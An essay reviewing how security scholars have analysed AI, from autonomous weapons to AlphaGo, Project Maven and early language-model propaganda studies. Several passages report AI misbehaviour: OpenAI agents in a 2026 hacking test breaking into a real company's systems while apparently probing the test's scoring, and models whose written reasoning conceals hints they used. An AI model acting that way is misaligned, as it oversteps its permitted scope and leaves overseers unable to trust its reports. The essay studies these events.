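Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who are mostly Harvard researchers but include a strategist at the US Army War College, argue that the omission has become dangerous. They describe conventional autonomous weapons as typically rule-based and predictable. They say learned systems differ in several ways, including opacity, drift (a decline in performance after deployment) and brittleness (a tendency to fail on unfamiliar cases). For example, engineers might train a targeting model on many landscapes but test and adjust it only in temperate Europe, and its performance in the tropics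 could get worse without anyone noticing.

Labels such as "human in the loop" miss some problems. Some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target, can switch between waiting for approval and attacking by themselves, so their label changes during the mission. A system that only advises a commander keeps a human in the loop, but people under time pressure often accept bad advice. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore propose stricter oversight for any military system that needs machine learning to function, in a way that brings risks such as misidentifying targets or drifting, and whose learned part contributes to decisions about lethal force, with or without human supervision. They also point out that Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon to review a weapon after a "substantial" update to its model but does not define "substantial".

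Their argument that existing definitions lump the two kinds of weapon together is convincing, since the Pentagon's wording covers a Harpy and a neural-network drone equally well. Their own criteria are harder to apply because outsiders seldom know whether a weapon needs a neural network to function. Manufacturers keep such details secret or exaggerate them. The paper's list of AI-enabled systems includes the Russian Geran-2, whose standard version flies to coordinates that operators enter before launch. It is also a position paper, so it draws on other people's studies of these failures and does not measure how often they occur in combat.

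### How far the field was fixated on weapons

Critics often complain that security scholars saw nothing in AI except killer robots. *AI Technologies and International Relations*, a 2024 article by Ingvild Bode, provides the fullest evidence on this point. Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark who has worked for years on autonomous weapons, examines whether scholars in her field need new concepts to study AI or can use existing ones. She presents the review as her own reading of the field, so it is a better guide to which subjects the literature covers than to how many papers deal with each.

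Bode confirms that early scholars of AI wrote mainly about war and security in the narrow sense, and about autonomous weapons in particular. She sorts the literature as of 2024 into four themes. Scholars of the balance of power ask what happens if one state leads in AI, and much of their work belongs to the arguments about national power that began around 2016. Scholars of governance ask how governments might regulate AI and what happens if they do not. A third group studies disinformation, especially Russian campaigns, and a fourth studies the ethics of handing decisions to machines. Weapons come up often in the work on governance and ethics, but the research on disinformation has little to do with them.

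Bode also found that strategic-studies scholars mostly kept their existing concepts and added AI to them. They tended to treat technology either as a neutral tool that states use or as a force with its own logic, to which states can only adapt. A scholar who holds either view has little reason to ask how a particular system works or fails.

Bahcecik's review for the International Political Science Association (IPSA), *Security Politics and Artificial Intelligence*, is less useful for judging the early years. It covers a pre-selected set of articles, most of them published between 2018 and 2022, and is not a systematic survey. The set includes work on epidemics, wildfires and Arctic communications as well as weapons. Bahcecik found that scholars often used "automation", "autonomy" and "AI" interchangeably, and that some gave no definition. Some also used the distinction between narrow and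 general AI to dismiss critics of autonomous weapons as alarmists.

Two more recent remarks sound like support for the complaint but are about more than weapons. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) describe a "prevailing preoccupation" among scholars and policymakers with AI in the conduct of war, which includes both weapons and software that recommends targets. They contrast this with the use of AI in deciding whether to go to war. They had a reason to stress the neglect of that subject, because they were introducing a collection of articles on it. In *War and peace in the age of AI*, Sticher writes that "most research focuses on the military realm", which includes logistics and intelligence as well as weapons. She also mentions a current emphasis on disinformation, which agrees with Bode. The complaint is therefore fair for the years before about 2016. Since then scholars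 have written about much more than weapons, although war still gets most of their attention.

### Why weapons came first

Limited technical familiarity is a poor explanation for why scholars focused on weapons. Arkin and Sharkey knew how robots worked, and they wrote about weapons too. AI researchers' first large collective statement on security, a July 2015 open letter signed by more than a thousand people in AI and robotics, was also about weapons, and warned that autonomous ones were feasible within years rather than decades. Limited familiarity better explains how scholars pictured these weapons. Few people in the debate had Sharkey's background, so most relied on labels such as "human in the loop", which didn't describe how a machine recognised its target.

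Another possible reason is that weapons were the systems available to study. This fits drones and Patriot batteries, which had crews, accidents and official inquiries, but not the fully autonomous weapons at the centre of the debate, which by Human Rights Watch's account did not exist. Few security scholars wrote about the AI scheduling software that the US military used to plan the movement of troops and supplies for the 1991 Gulf War, though it had been in use for more than a decade before Arkin's report.

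Existing law made autonomous weapons much easier to write about than scheduling software. The laws of war already require armies to distinguish fighters from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm, and the 1977 protocol requires its member states to check that new weapons are lawful. Scholars could judge a hypothetical robot by these rules, as Arkin and Sharkey both did. No comparable body of law covered a program that sorted intelligence reports or planned supply convoys.

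Diplomacy then kept attention on weapons. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reports in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* that governments until recently limited their multilateral talks on military AI to lethal autonomous weapons. The Geneva meetings gave scholars a yearly audience and a reason to keep refining definitions. But the subject is older than the talks, because Arkin, Sparrow and Singer had all published on it at least five years before the first meeting, and Sharkey had helped to found one of the groups that campaigned for the talks.

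## 2016–2019: Narrow AI and the balance of power

In March 2016 the computer program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. The program could only play Go, and its maker, DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, refused to work with armed forces. Even so, the match helped change what security scholars wrote about. Many had been asking how a weapon would pick its target, and over the next two years they began to ask which country would lead in AI and how much power that lead would bring.

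### AlphaGo and Project Maven

Computers had mastered chess by searching through huge numbers of possible moves and replies, guided by knowledge that programmers had written down. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, this way in 1997. The method fails in Go, where a player has about 250 legal moves each turn, compared with about 35 in chess.

DeepMind's engineers trained a neural network on 30 million positions from strong players' Go games until it could predict the next move 57% of the time. They then made versions of the network play each other and adjusted its weights to favour moves that led to wins. A second network learned to estimate, from any position, which side would win. With both networks, the program could ignore most continuations and look closely at a few. DeepMind's researchers wrote in *Nature* in January 2016 that people had thought a program that could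 beat a professional Go player was at least a decade away.

Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, reported in 2017 that Lee's defeat had led senior Chinese officers to hold seminars on AI. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in China, and two months later the Chinese government published a national plan for leading the world in AI. Officials had begun work on the plan before Ke's match. *Algorithms at War* (Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo, 2020) draws on Kania's research to describe a 2017 Chinese war-gaming contest in which a program called CASIA-Prophet beat teams of human players by 7 to 1.

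The Pentagon had a more practical reason for its interest. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, so in April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven to build software that would find and label the people and vehicles in it. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, pointed out that the task is the same as tagging holiday photographs. After more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter protesting the company's work on Maven, Google said in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract. The Pentagon had found that it depended on skills that civilian firms could withdraw, so the strength of a country's AI industry became a military question.

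Politicians were drawing the same conclusion. In September 2017 Russian president Vladimir Putin said of AI, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world."

### Narrow machines and large effects

Some scholars had started on the subject before AlphaGo's victory. On 25 November 2015, two months before DeepMind's article, Payne introduced a new paper with Kareem Ayoub in a blog post titled *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command*. In the paper, *Strategy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Ayoub and Payne (2016) argued that AI would disrupt existing balances of power "in the very near future". They expected this from narrow, modular systems, each optimised for a particular environment by engineers, and considered general AI a more distant prospect.

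Their reasoning began with psychology. If strategy consists of people making decisions under pressure, a machine that helps make those decisions changes strategy, even if it is good at only one part of the job. In his blog post, Payne applied this to mission command, the British military practice in which commanders say what they want and leave the method to subordinates, who need good judgement to choose it.

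Payne was more cautious about machines that could do all of a strategist's work. Two months after Lee's defeat, Payne (2016) argued in *Strategy, creativity and artificial intelligence* that machines would make good strategists, but not "any time soon". He thought they would first need creativity and something like motives of their own. He returned to the subject in a 2021 book and later revised his view.

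In 2017 the Belfer Center published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a study by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Allen and Chan compared AI with four earlier technologies that had transformed national security: nuclear weapons, aircraft and rockets, cyber tools and biotechnology. They predicted that AI would change military, information and economic power, and that with further progress it could transform national security as much as nuclear weapons had.

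Their argument also relied on narrow AI. They thought that the machine learning of 2017 could already automate much of the work of reading satellite images and defending computer networks. Military and intelligence work that had taken many people would then take few or none, which would help rich countries with small populations. The argument holds even if general AI is a century away, because it requires only systems that each replace one kind of worker.

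Allen and Chan's most successful prediction was about forgery. In July 2017, some months before the word "deepfake" came into use, they warned that AI was making fake audio and video better and cheaper, and that this would undermine trust in many institutions. In July 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that an impostor had used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. Such forgery is now cheap, but there is much less evidence that it has caused a general collapse of trust, partly because people lost faith in many institutions for other reasons.

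### Why Horowitz left out general AI

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, objected to treating AI as a weapon. He compared it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, a technology that engineers build into many others. The Reaper drone, for example, has a remote pilot, but a version flown by an algorithm would look the same from outside because only the software would differ.

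He then applied his theory of how military innovations spread, which he had developed from cases such as the aircraft carrier. Britain's navy invented the carrier in 1918 but used it mainly to launch planes that spotted targets for battleships, because its admirals had risen through the battleship fleet. The American and Japanese navies used it as a floating airfield. According to the theory, an innovation spreads quickly if it is cheap and disturbs few careers, and slowly if it is expensive or threatens the people in charge.

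Horowitz could not tell whether AI would spread quickly, so he worked out two scenarios. If armed forces could adapt commercial software, the technology would spread fast and nobody would keep a lead for long. The competition would resemble the rivalry in steel and chemicals among the industrial countries of the late nineteenth century. If armies instead needed programs with no civilian counterpart, such as software for coordinating a whole battle, or if training required more computing power than most countries could afford, the first countries to succeed would stay ahead.

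He considered only narrow AI in the article, for three reasons. He expected narrow applications to affect armed forces most over the next two decades. Specialists disagreed about whether AI that surpassed people would come in the short to medium term or in hundreds of years, so he had no date to plan around. He also doubted that one country could get so far ahead in general AI that others could not catch up.

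Horowitz's evidence of disagreement included a survey in which, he wrote, only half of AI researchers believed that AI could write a best-selling book by 2049. He misread the survey, in which Katja Grace and her colleagues had asked each researcher for probabilities. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2049. The mistake mattered little to his argument, because he needed only to show that the timing was uncertain. But the researchers' forecasts were not a safe guide either. They expected AI to write good high-school essays by about 2026, and ChatGPT was writing passable ones at the end of 2022.

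Horowitz's restriction to narrow AI was partly a limit on scope and partly a forecast. He wrote that general AI was "beyond the scope of this paper", which makes no claim about the future. Later events cannot prove it wrong, though a critic could say he left out something important. He also stated that narrow applications would matter most for two decades, a forecast that people can check against events through 2038.

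Horowitz's forecast already looks doubtful. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for work with their most advanced models. In December it opened a website, GenAI.mil, that offered Google's Gemini to about three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. These are general-purpose language models, but narrow systems still do much of the work closest to combat, such as recognising targets. Horowitz could therefore still be right about weapons, even if he is wrong about headquarters.

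Such models fit in the middle of Horowitz's own spectrum, which ran from AlphaGo to superintelligence. He called this middle category "transformative AI", meaning AI that can go beyond a single task without surpassing people at everything. He gave it one sentence, but many later arguments about narrow and general AI were really about this category.

His two scenarios have both come partly true. The most capable models come from commercial companies, as in his first scenario, but the cost of building them has risen, as in his second. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four firms planned to invest that much in a year, mostly in computing. Yet followers have not fallen far behind. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi released a model that anyone can download in September 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi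 introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. Xiaomi reported that it scored 46.3 on a composite index of ability, while the leading model, from Anthropic, scored 58 later that month.

Horowitz said that high computing costs could favour the rich even if the technology was commercial, so these facts do not refute him. But they show that he did not separate the question of who can afford to train a leading model from the question of who can get a fairly good one, and strategists need answers to both.

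### Payne and Kissinger on machines that decide

In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the journal *Survival*, Payne (2018) agreed that current AI was "rather narrow and brittle" but thought it would change strategy more deeply than the atomic bomb had. Bernard Brodie had reportedly felt, on hearing of the bomb, that everything he had written was obsolete. Payne thought Brodie was mistaken. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, frightened leaders still had to guess at each other's intentions, as leaders always had. An AI system weighing such choices would feel no fear or wounded pride, which had never been true of a decision-maker before.

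Payne predicted from this that AI would favour the attacker. An attacker has the initiative, and a fast enough machine might overwhelm the defence before it could respond. He also cited psychological research showing that people value what they already hold more than what they might gain, and take bigger gambles to avoid a loss. Defenders therefore tend to fight harder than attackers. A machine would not have this attachment, so the defender would lose that advantage.

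The second argument assumed that AI would not share human biases. This was reasonable for a program like AlphaGo, which engineers had rewarded only for winning, but it is less reasonable for a model that has learned from human writing. Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave the model classic tests of judgement and found that it showed some human biases, including sensitivity to how a choice is worded. Cheap drones have made it harder to advance in Ukraine, but people still steer most of them, so the war has not settled whether AI favours attack.

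Payne's warning about how machines follow orders held up better. He wrote that modern AI faithfully maximises whatever reward people set for it, and that the danger lies in the difference between how a machine solves a problem and how the people who set it would have. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to attack a real company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

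Payne also wrote that few people, if any, could speak convincingly about the science, the military organisation and the strategy at once. But AI researchers published their results eagerly, so an interested generalist could become reasonably well informed about the state of the art. Brodie, at Yale in 1946, could not follow the secret work on the hydrogen bomb this way. But OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size and how the company had trained it. Strategists can still test such models, but they can no longer read how the companies built them.

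In "How the Enlightenment Ends", a 2018 essay in *The Atlantic*, Henry Kissinger recalled that he had almost skipped a conference session on AI, but stayed to hear about a program that was going to challenge the best Go players. He wrote that he lacked technical competence and had therefore arranged informal discussions with people from technology and the humanities. He also observed that AI developers were as inexperienced in politics and philosophy as he was in technology.

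Kissinger worried that AI might produce unintended results, change how people think, and reach good answers without being able to explain them. He concluded that society was philosophically unprepared for AI, and he asked the US government to consider a presidential commission of eminent thinkers. He did not distinguish narrow from general AI. His main example was a game-playing program, but he wrote about human reason as a whole.

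Despite his discussions with specialists, Kissinger made a basic error. He wrote that automation deals with means, while AI deals with ends and sets its own objectives. This was untrue of the programs he described. DeepMind's engineers set the goal of winning, and the program found moves that served it. Payne stated this correctly the same year. Kissinger's claim is closer to the truth for today's agents, which can choose intermediate goals in pursuit of a broad instruction, although people still give the instruction.

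Kissinger's worry about explanations has held up better, though not in the form he expected. Language models readily explain themselves, but the explanations may be wrong. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, slipped hints into test questions and checked whether models that used a hint admitted it in their written reasoning. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time. Kissinger did not become more optimistic about AI. After Kissinger died, the historian Jeremi Suri wrote in *The Spectator* that Kissinger, in his last book, written with the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, had warned that AI was close to taking control of the planet from humans.

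### Armies as the obstacle

In *Algorithms at War*, Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo focused more on the organisations that would use AI than on the technology. They agreed that AI could help armed forces predict supply needs, search video and coordinate drones, but argued that officers can resist new technology to protect their budgets and careers. The US Army still had advocates of horse cavalry in August 1939, and the Marine Corps had resisted buying armed drones since 2004, although its ground troops had urgently asked for them.

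They also assumed a technical limit. Deep learning finds patterns in past data, they wrote, so AI has trouble with situations unlike earlier ones. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy knew that there were missiles on the island, but he needed to know how far the Soviet leaders would go to protect them, and no archive of similar cases existed. Language models have since weakened this limit without removing it. Their main argument did not depend on the limit, because even a perfect forecast would still have to pass through the same bureaucracy and reach leaders who might not believe it.

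Jensen and colleagues made two factual mistakes, one about AI and one about policy, their own subject. They described supervised learning as an alternative to deep learning, but supervised learning means training on examples that people have labelled, and a deep network can learn that way, as AlexNet did. They also wrote that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 prohibited lethal autonomous systems, when it only required senior officials to approve some of them. The second mistake is more serious because they used it as evidence that law was already holding the United States back.

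Jensen and colleagues' best prediction was about propaganda. Russia's campaign during the 2016 American election had used people to write false stories, and they expected the next one to use software that wrote stories to suit each reader's preferences. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did, and raised almost three times as much in donations as professional canvassers did. This was an experiment, so it shows what a propagandist could do but doesn't measure how well real campaigns work.

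### How the assumptions have fared

The table sets out the assumption about AI in each text and whether the author's conclusion needed it.

| Text | Capability assumption | What has happened since | Did the conclusion depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayoub and Payne (2016) | Narrow AI will soon matter in war, and general AI is distant | The leading models of 2026 do many tasks, though people dispute whether to call them general AI | Only on the claim about narrow AI |
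| Allen and Chan (2017) | Existing machine learning can replace much skilled labour, and forgery will become cheap | By 2025 an impostor could imitate a secretary of state | Yes, and the assumption about forgery held |
| Horowitz (2018) | Narrow applications will matter most to armed forces until about 2038 | The Pentagon adopted general-purpose language models in 2025 | No. His points about cost and organisation apply to both kinds |
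| Payne (2018) | AI is narrow, lacks human biases and pursues the goal it is given | Language models show some human biases. In 2026 agents attacked a real company during a test | Yes for the advantage to attackers, no for the warning about orders |
| Kissinger (2018) | AI sets its own ends and cannot explain itself | People still set the broad goals. Tests in 2025 found models' explanations unreliable | Partly. His worry about unexplained advice needs only the second claim |
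| Jensen and colleagues (2020) | AI fails in situations unlike its past data | By 2026 models handled many new tasks, but unevenly | Very little. The argument is about institutions |

Most of the conclusions that held up concern what armies and governments do with AI, the subject these scholars knew best. Horowitz correctly predicted that the armed forces would readily accept Maven, because it sped up existing work without threatening fighter pilots or anyone else of high status. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the spending limit to almost $1.3 billion on its contract for the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that Palantir built from the project. Horowitz had contrasted Maven with the X-47B, an experimental armed drone that could fly from aircraft carriers by itself. The Navy chose instead to buy a refuelling drone that supports piloted aircraft.

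Businesses have also adopted AI unevenly. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit was still 37%.

The comparison with electricity also deserves credit for preparing readers for a technology with uses far from the battlefield, when many people still pictured robots. It quickly became common. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) repeated it two months after Horowitz's article, but Horowitz and Allen helped write that report, so it was not an independent judgement. The comparison is also hard to test, because almost any outcome would fit it except a technology with only one use. Nor does it indicate how fast AI would spread. American factories took about forty years to convert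 to electric power, far longer than chatbots took to spread.

Scholars who thought of AI as a set of bounded tasks tended to expect it to improve things that countries already had. CSET (2021), a research centre at Georgetown University, complained that many analyses of the rivalry between the United States and China looked at how AI might make existing aircraft, businesses and nations perhaps 10% faster and stronger. That criticism fits parts of this work well, including the passages on missile supplies and drone footage, but it does not fit Payne, who expected AI to change who makes decisions.

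### The transformer goes unnoticed

Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017, three months before Putin's remark. Allen and Chan finished writing too early to consider it. Payne's *Survival* article appeared fifteen months after the transformer paper, but its notes don't cite that paper. They cite DeepMind's Go paper, a program that beat a pilot in simulated air combat, and a study of helicopters that learn aerobatics. Horowitz discussed image recognition, drone swarms and programs that train by competing with each other. Jensen and colleagues discussed software that handles language, but relied mostly on research from 2014.

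Security scholars would have found it hard to do better at the time. The transformer's inventors tested it mainly on translation between English, German and French, and in 2017 it looked like a faster way to translate. OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018, a month after Horowitz's article came out. Few machine-learning researchers then expected that a transformer trained on more text, with more computing power, would be able to write essays and computer programs.

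AlphaGo was also a misleading guide to what came next. Its engineers could have it play millions of games because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. War has neither, and Payne noted that strategic decisions involve ambiguous data and ambiguous goals. A scholar who expected AI to reach general military planning through AlphaGo's method would have had good reason to think it was a long way off. Language models avoided this problem because they learned from what people had written, including about war. A draft of *Algorithms at War* was already circulating in 2018, but the article did not appear in a journal issue until 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3.

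## 2019–2022: Language models before ChatGPT

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages, and by November 2019 anyone who could do a little programming could download the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers and made people apply for access until November 2021.

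Security scholars therefore had three years to try out a language model before ChatGPT made it easy, but few did. In *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in *International Security*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) listed the questions that scholars of military AI had been asking. According to the long extracts on OODA Loop, a trade website, these were whether war at machine speed would favour attackers, whether AI would undermine deterrence or violate human rights, how states would control automated soldiers, and which countries would gain power. None of these questions is about software that writes. Goldfarb and Lindsay drew up the list to criticise scholars who pictured machines replacing soldiers, so it is not a neutral survey. They counted Kenneth Payne among these scholars for his book *I, Warbot* (2021).

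The exceptions mostly worked on propaganda and extremism. Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, who studied terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, trained GPT-2 on extremist writings and later tested how readily GPT-3 would imitate such writings. Two other teams studied whether a government could use such models to deceive the public.

### GPT-2 and the seized ship

*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) tested whether readers believed news stories written by GPT-2. Sarah Kreps is a political scientist at Cornell University, Miles McCain was a student at Stanford, and Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI. OpenAI gave them access under a non-disclosure agreement, so they could test the largest model in the summer of 2019, months before the public could download it.

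The researchers started with a *New York Times* report on North Korea's protest after the United States seized one of its cargo ships, the *Wise Honest*. They gave GPT-2 the first sentence or two, and it wrote the rest. For each of three model sizes, they recruited about 500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for online tasks. Participants read either the original article or a machine-written one and rated its credibility.

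GPT-2 often wrote nonsense. One story digressed to Easter cakes, and another gave "DPRK", the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. The study's *Appendix* (2020) says that the team discarded stories with obvious errors and kept the most convincing, because a propagandist would do the same. Even so, one of the stories it prints as test material for the smallest model contains the sentence about Kim's father.

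Most readers could not tell machine-written articles from real ones. OpenAI reported in August 2019 that 72% of one group found the machine-written text credible, compared with 83% for the real article. In November it reported average credibility scores out of ten for three models: 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million and 6.91 for the 1.5-billion. Participants' party loyalties affected which stories they believed, but reading the stories did little to change their views on policy.

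The sample was not typical of Americans. At least half the participants were Democrats, against about a third of the public, and more than half had a college degree. The study also had a conflict of interest, because OpenAI had already said that GPT-2 was dangerous and one of its employees helped test the claim. However, the team published its data and code, so other researchers can check the analysis.

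Later work supports the finding that people cannot recognise machine-written text. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) asked thousands of people whether a person or a model had written various personal profiles. Participants were right 50–52% of the time, about as good as guessing. The finding that such text hardly changes opinions has not held up as well. The stories about the ship were a weak test of persuasion because they were news reports that made no particular argument.

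### GPT-3 and propaganda

In May 2021 Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova of Georgetown's CSET published the results of a broader test in *Truth, Lies, and Automation*. Buchanan had helped to correct strategists' views on tracing cyber attacks, and Lohn brought technical skill as a former information scientist at RAND. According to the report, the team received free access to GPT-3. Lohn told Breaking Defense (*Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale*, 2021) that the team needed only a small dataset and half an hour of extra training to make a model write like *The New York Times*.

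The team tested GPT-3 on six tasks that disinformation campaigns commonly involve. It was best at producing many short messages on one theme, such as denying climate change, and needed little human help. It could turn a headline into a story, and could rewrite a news article to favour a different view, although the team tested this only on a small scale. It easily imitated the style of QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, but the team did not know how potential followers would react. A person working with the model could, within minutes, write messages aimed at a particular religious or racial group, which contained stereotypes and racist language.

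For the last task, the team used GPT-3 to write messages about sanctions on China and the withdrawal from Afghanistan. The share of survey respondents who opposed the sanctions doubled after they read five short messages that people had picked from the model's output. The survey measured opinions straight after reading, when any effect is likely to be strongest.

CSET concluded that GPT-3 would let the people running a disinformation campaign write far more but would not replace all of them. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) reported that the team thought no existing system could do all the work of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran the 2016 disinformation campaign. The team called its results a low-end estimate because a government would have more money and fewer scruples.

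That estimate was indeed low. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, had GPT-3 write articles that made the same claims as real foreign propaganda. About 24% of people who had read nothing agreed with the claims, compared with 47% of those who read the original propaganda and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. Hackenburg and colleagues found that by 2026 newer models were more persuasive than expert human debaters.

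In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied a website with links to Russia that began using OpenAI's models in 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and survey participants found them as persuasive as the earlier ones, much as CSET had predicted. But in May 2024 OpenAI said it had disrupted five covert campaigns that used its models, and that none appeared to have gained a much larger audience by using them. Propagandists still have to get people to read their work, and CSET had made a similar point when it advised governments to go after fake accounts rather than spend effort identifying machine-written text.

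By using the models, both teams learned that the results depended heavily on the person who wrote the prompt and chose among the answers. A scholar who had only read about GPT-3 could easily have missed this and asked what the model could do alone. But both teams tested the models only on writing propaganda, so their results were little evidence of whether the same models could become useful for planning or programming.

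### Cheap prediction and human judgement

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay did not test any models, but both had relevant backgrounds. Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, had co-written a book on the economics of machine learning, and Lindsay, a political scientist, has a master's degree in computer science. They had already set out much of the argument of their 2022 article in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, a short 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution.

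They begin by dividing a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, so it includes naming the object in a photograph as well as forecasting tomorrow's weather. Judgement means deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be. In the usual notation of decision theory, the best action $a$ is the one with the highest value of

$$\sum_s p(s \mid d)\,u(a,s),$$

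where $d$ is the data, $s$ is a possible state of the world, $p$ is its probability and $u$ is the value of taking that action in that state. Machine learning estimates $p$, and people supply $u$.

Suppose a program estimates a 90% chance that a building is an enemy headquarters and a 10% chance that it is a school. A commander who considers hitting a school four times as bad as hitting a headquarters is good should attack, because the chance of a headquarters only has to be above 80%. A commander who considers it twenty times as bad should hold fire, because the chance would have to be above about 95%.

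Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that data and judgement are what economists call complements of prediction, meaning that they become more valuable as prediction gets cheaper. Butter is a complement of bread, because when bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and want more butter. They expect that as machine learning makes prediction cheaper, armed forces will make more predictions, and will need more data to make them and more people to decide what to do about them.

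Good data and clear judgement are harder to find in war than in business. Wars are rare, the enemy hides and lies, and people disagree about what a war is for. How useful AI will be therefore depends on the task:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines can take over, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, because a weapon may attack the wrong target |
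| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

Goldfarb and Lindsay also expected the enemy to adapt. If software got good at solving a problem, a clever opponent would change the problem by inventing new tactics, corrupting the data or hiding among civilians. It would also try to divide the people whose judgement the system relied on, for example by spreading disinformation. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expected wars with AI to be long and inconclusive, although many other scholars expected faster ones. They also thought that junior soldiers would need to understand politics and be able to reprogram their equipment in the field. They concluded that AI would make people more important in war.

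### What if machines can judge?

The argument that cheaper prediction makes human judgement more valuable holds only if machines cannot supply the judgement themselves. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb found that in complex situations, the effect of better prediction on the importance of judgement depends largely on whether it allows the whole decision to be automated. In a Georgia Tech press release about the article, Lindsay asked when people would automate judgement, or whether some parts of it could not be automated.

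In a 2020 Brookings paper, two scholars argued that machines had no understanding of why their predictions mattered. They attributed the recent excitement about AI to better prediction, and saw no progress towards automating the human mind. Their paper mentions translation software but not GPT-3, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier.

Language models complicate this because, although they are strictly prediction machines, the text they predict includes people's explanations of what matters and why. If an officer asks a model whether an attack would cause too much harm to civilians, it can give a reasoned answer that weighs the considerations. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, which gives the models some information about human preferences. The answer may be poor, but the model is estimating $u$ as well as $p$.

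The argument is easiest to defend today if judgement means the authority to decide. A model may predict what a government would want, but the government has to answer for its choice to voters, allies and courts. If ministers disagree about how many civilian deaths a target is worth, they have not yet made the decision the model is supposed to predict, and a more capable model would not solve that problem. Lindsay's later article *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* puts more weight on the lack of data and stable institutions in war, which better software cannot easily fix.

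This defence can also answer Gerras and Hill (2025), who argue in a US Army War College publication that AI is poised to make better decisions than the most experienced commanders. Much of a commander's intuition consists of recognising a familiar situation and sensing what will happen next, which Goldfarb and Lindsay would call prediction. A machine could predict better than a commander and still need a person to set the aims of the war.

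But the defence supports only part of their conclusion. They wrote that if people can specify their judgement in advance, an organisation can concentrate decisions at the top and let machines carry them out. Language models make this easier, because a general can describe an intention in ordinary words and a model can apply it to cases the general did not foresee. A few people might then become much more important, and most others less important.

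There are already signs of this in targeting. Emelia Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a CSET report on the Maven software, described how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people in exercises to do work that had taken American forces more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. Each of the 20 may carry more responsibility than before, as Goldfarb and Lindsay expected. Their article was about machine learning's need for human help, but the number of people has fallen sharply. Exercises lack an enemy trying to corrupt the data, so the army might need more people in a real war.

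### The National Security Commission on AI

In 2018, the US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise Congress and the president. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, led the Commission, and Robert Work, who had started Project Maven, was his deputy. The other 13 members included computer scientists such as Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google, so the Commission had far more technical knowledge than a typical group of strategists.

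The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence published its final report in March 2021, about nine months after GPT-3 came out. Baele and Bukhari quote the report's description of AI as "the most powerful tool in generations", with uses that would "reorganize the world". The second phrase adapts a remark by Thomas Edison about electricity. The Commission warned that the United States was not prepared to compete in AI, and urged the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be ready for it by 2025.

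The report discussed machine-written text mainly as a danger. It warned that AI could produce original text and fake images and sound that would be very hard to tell from the real thing, and could aim this material at people whose beliefs the software had learned. This was a sound reading of the evidence from GPT-2. Schmidt had told the Commission in October 2020 that fake video and text would only get worse. Kreps and colleagues commented that this discussion lacked an understanding of the technology, which had to come first.

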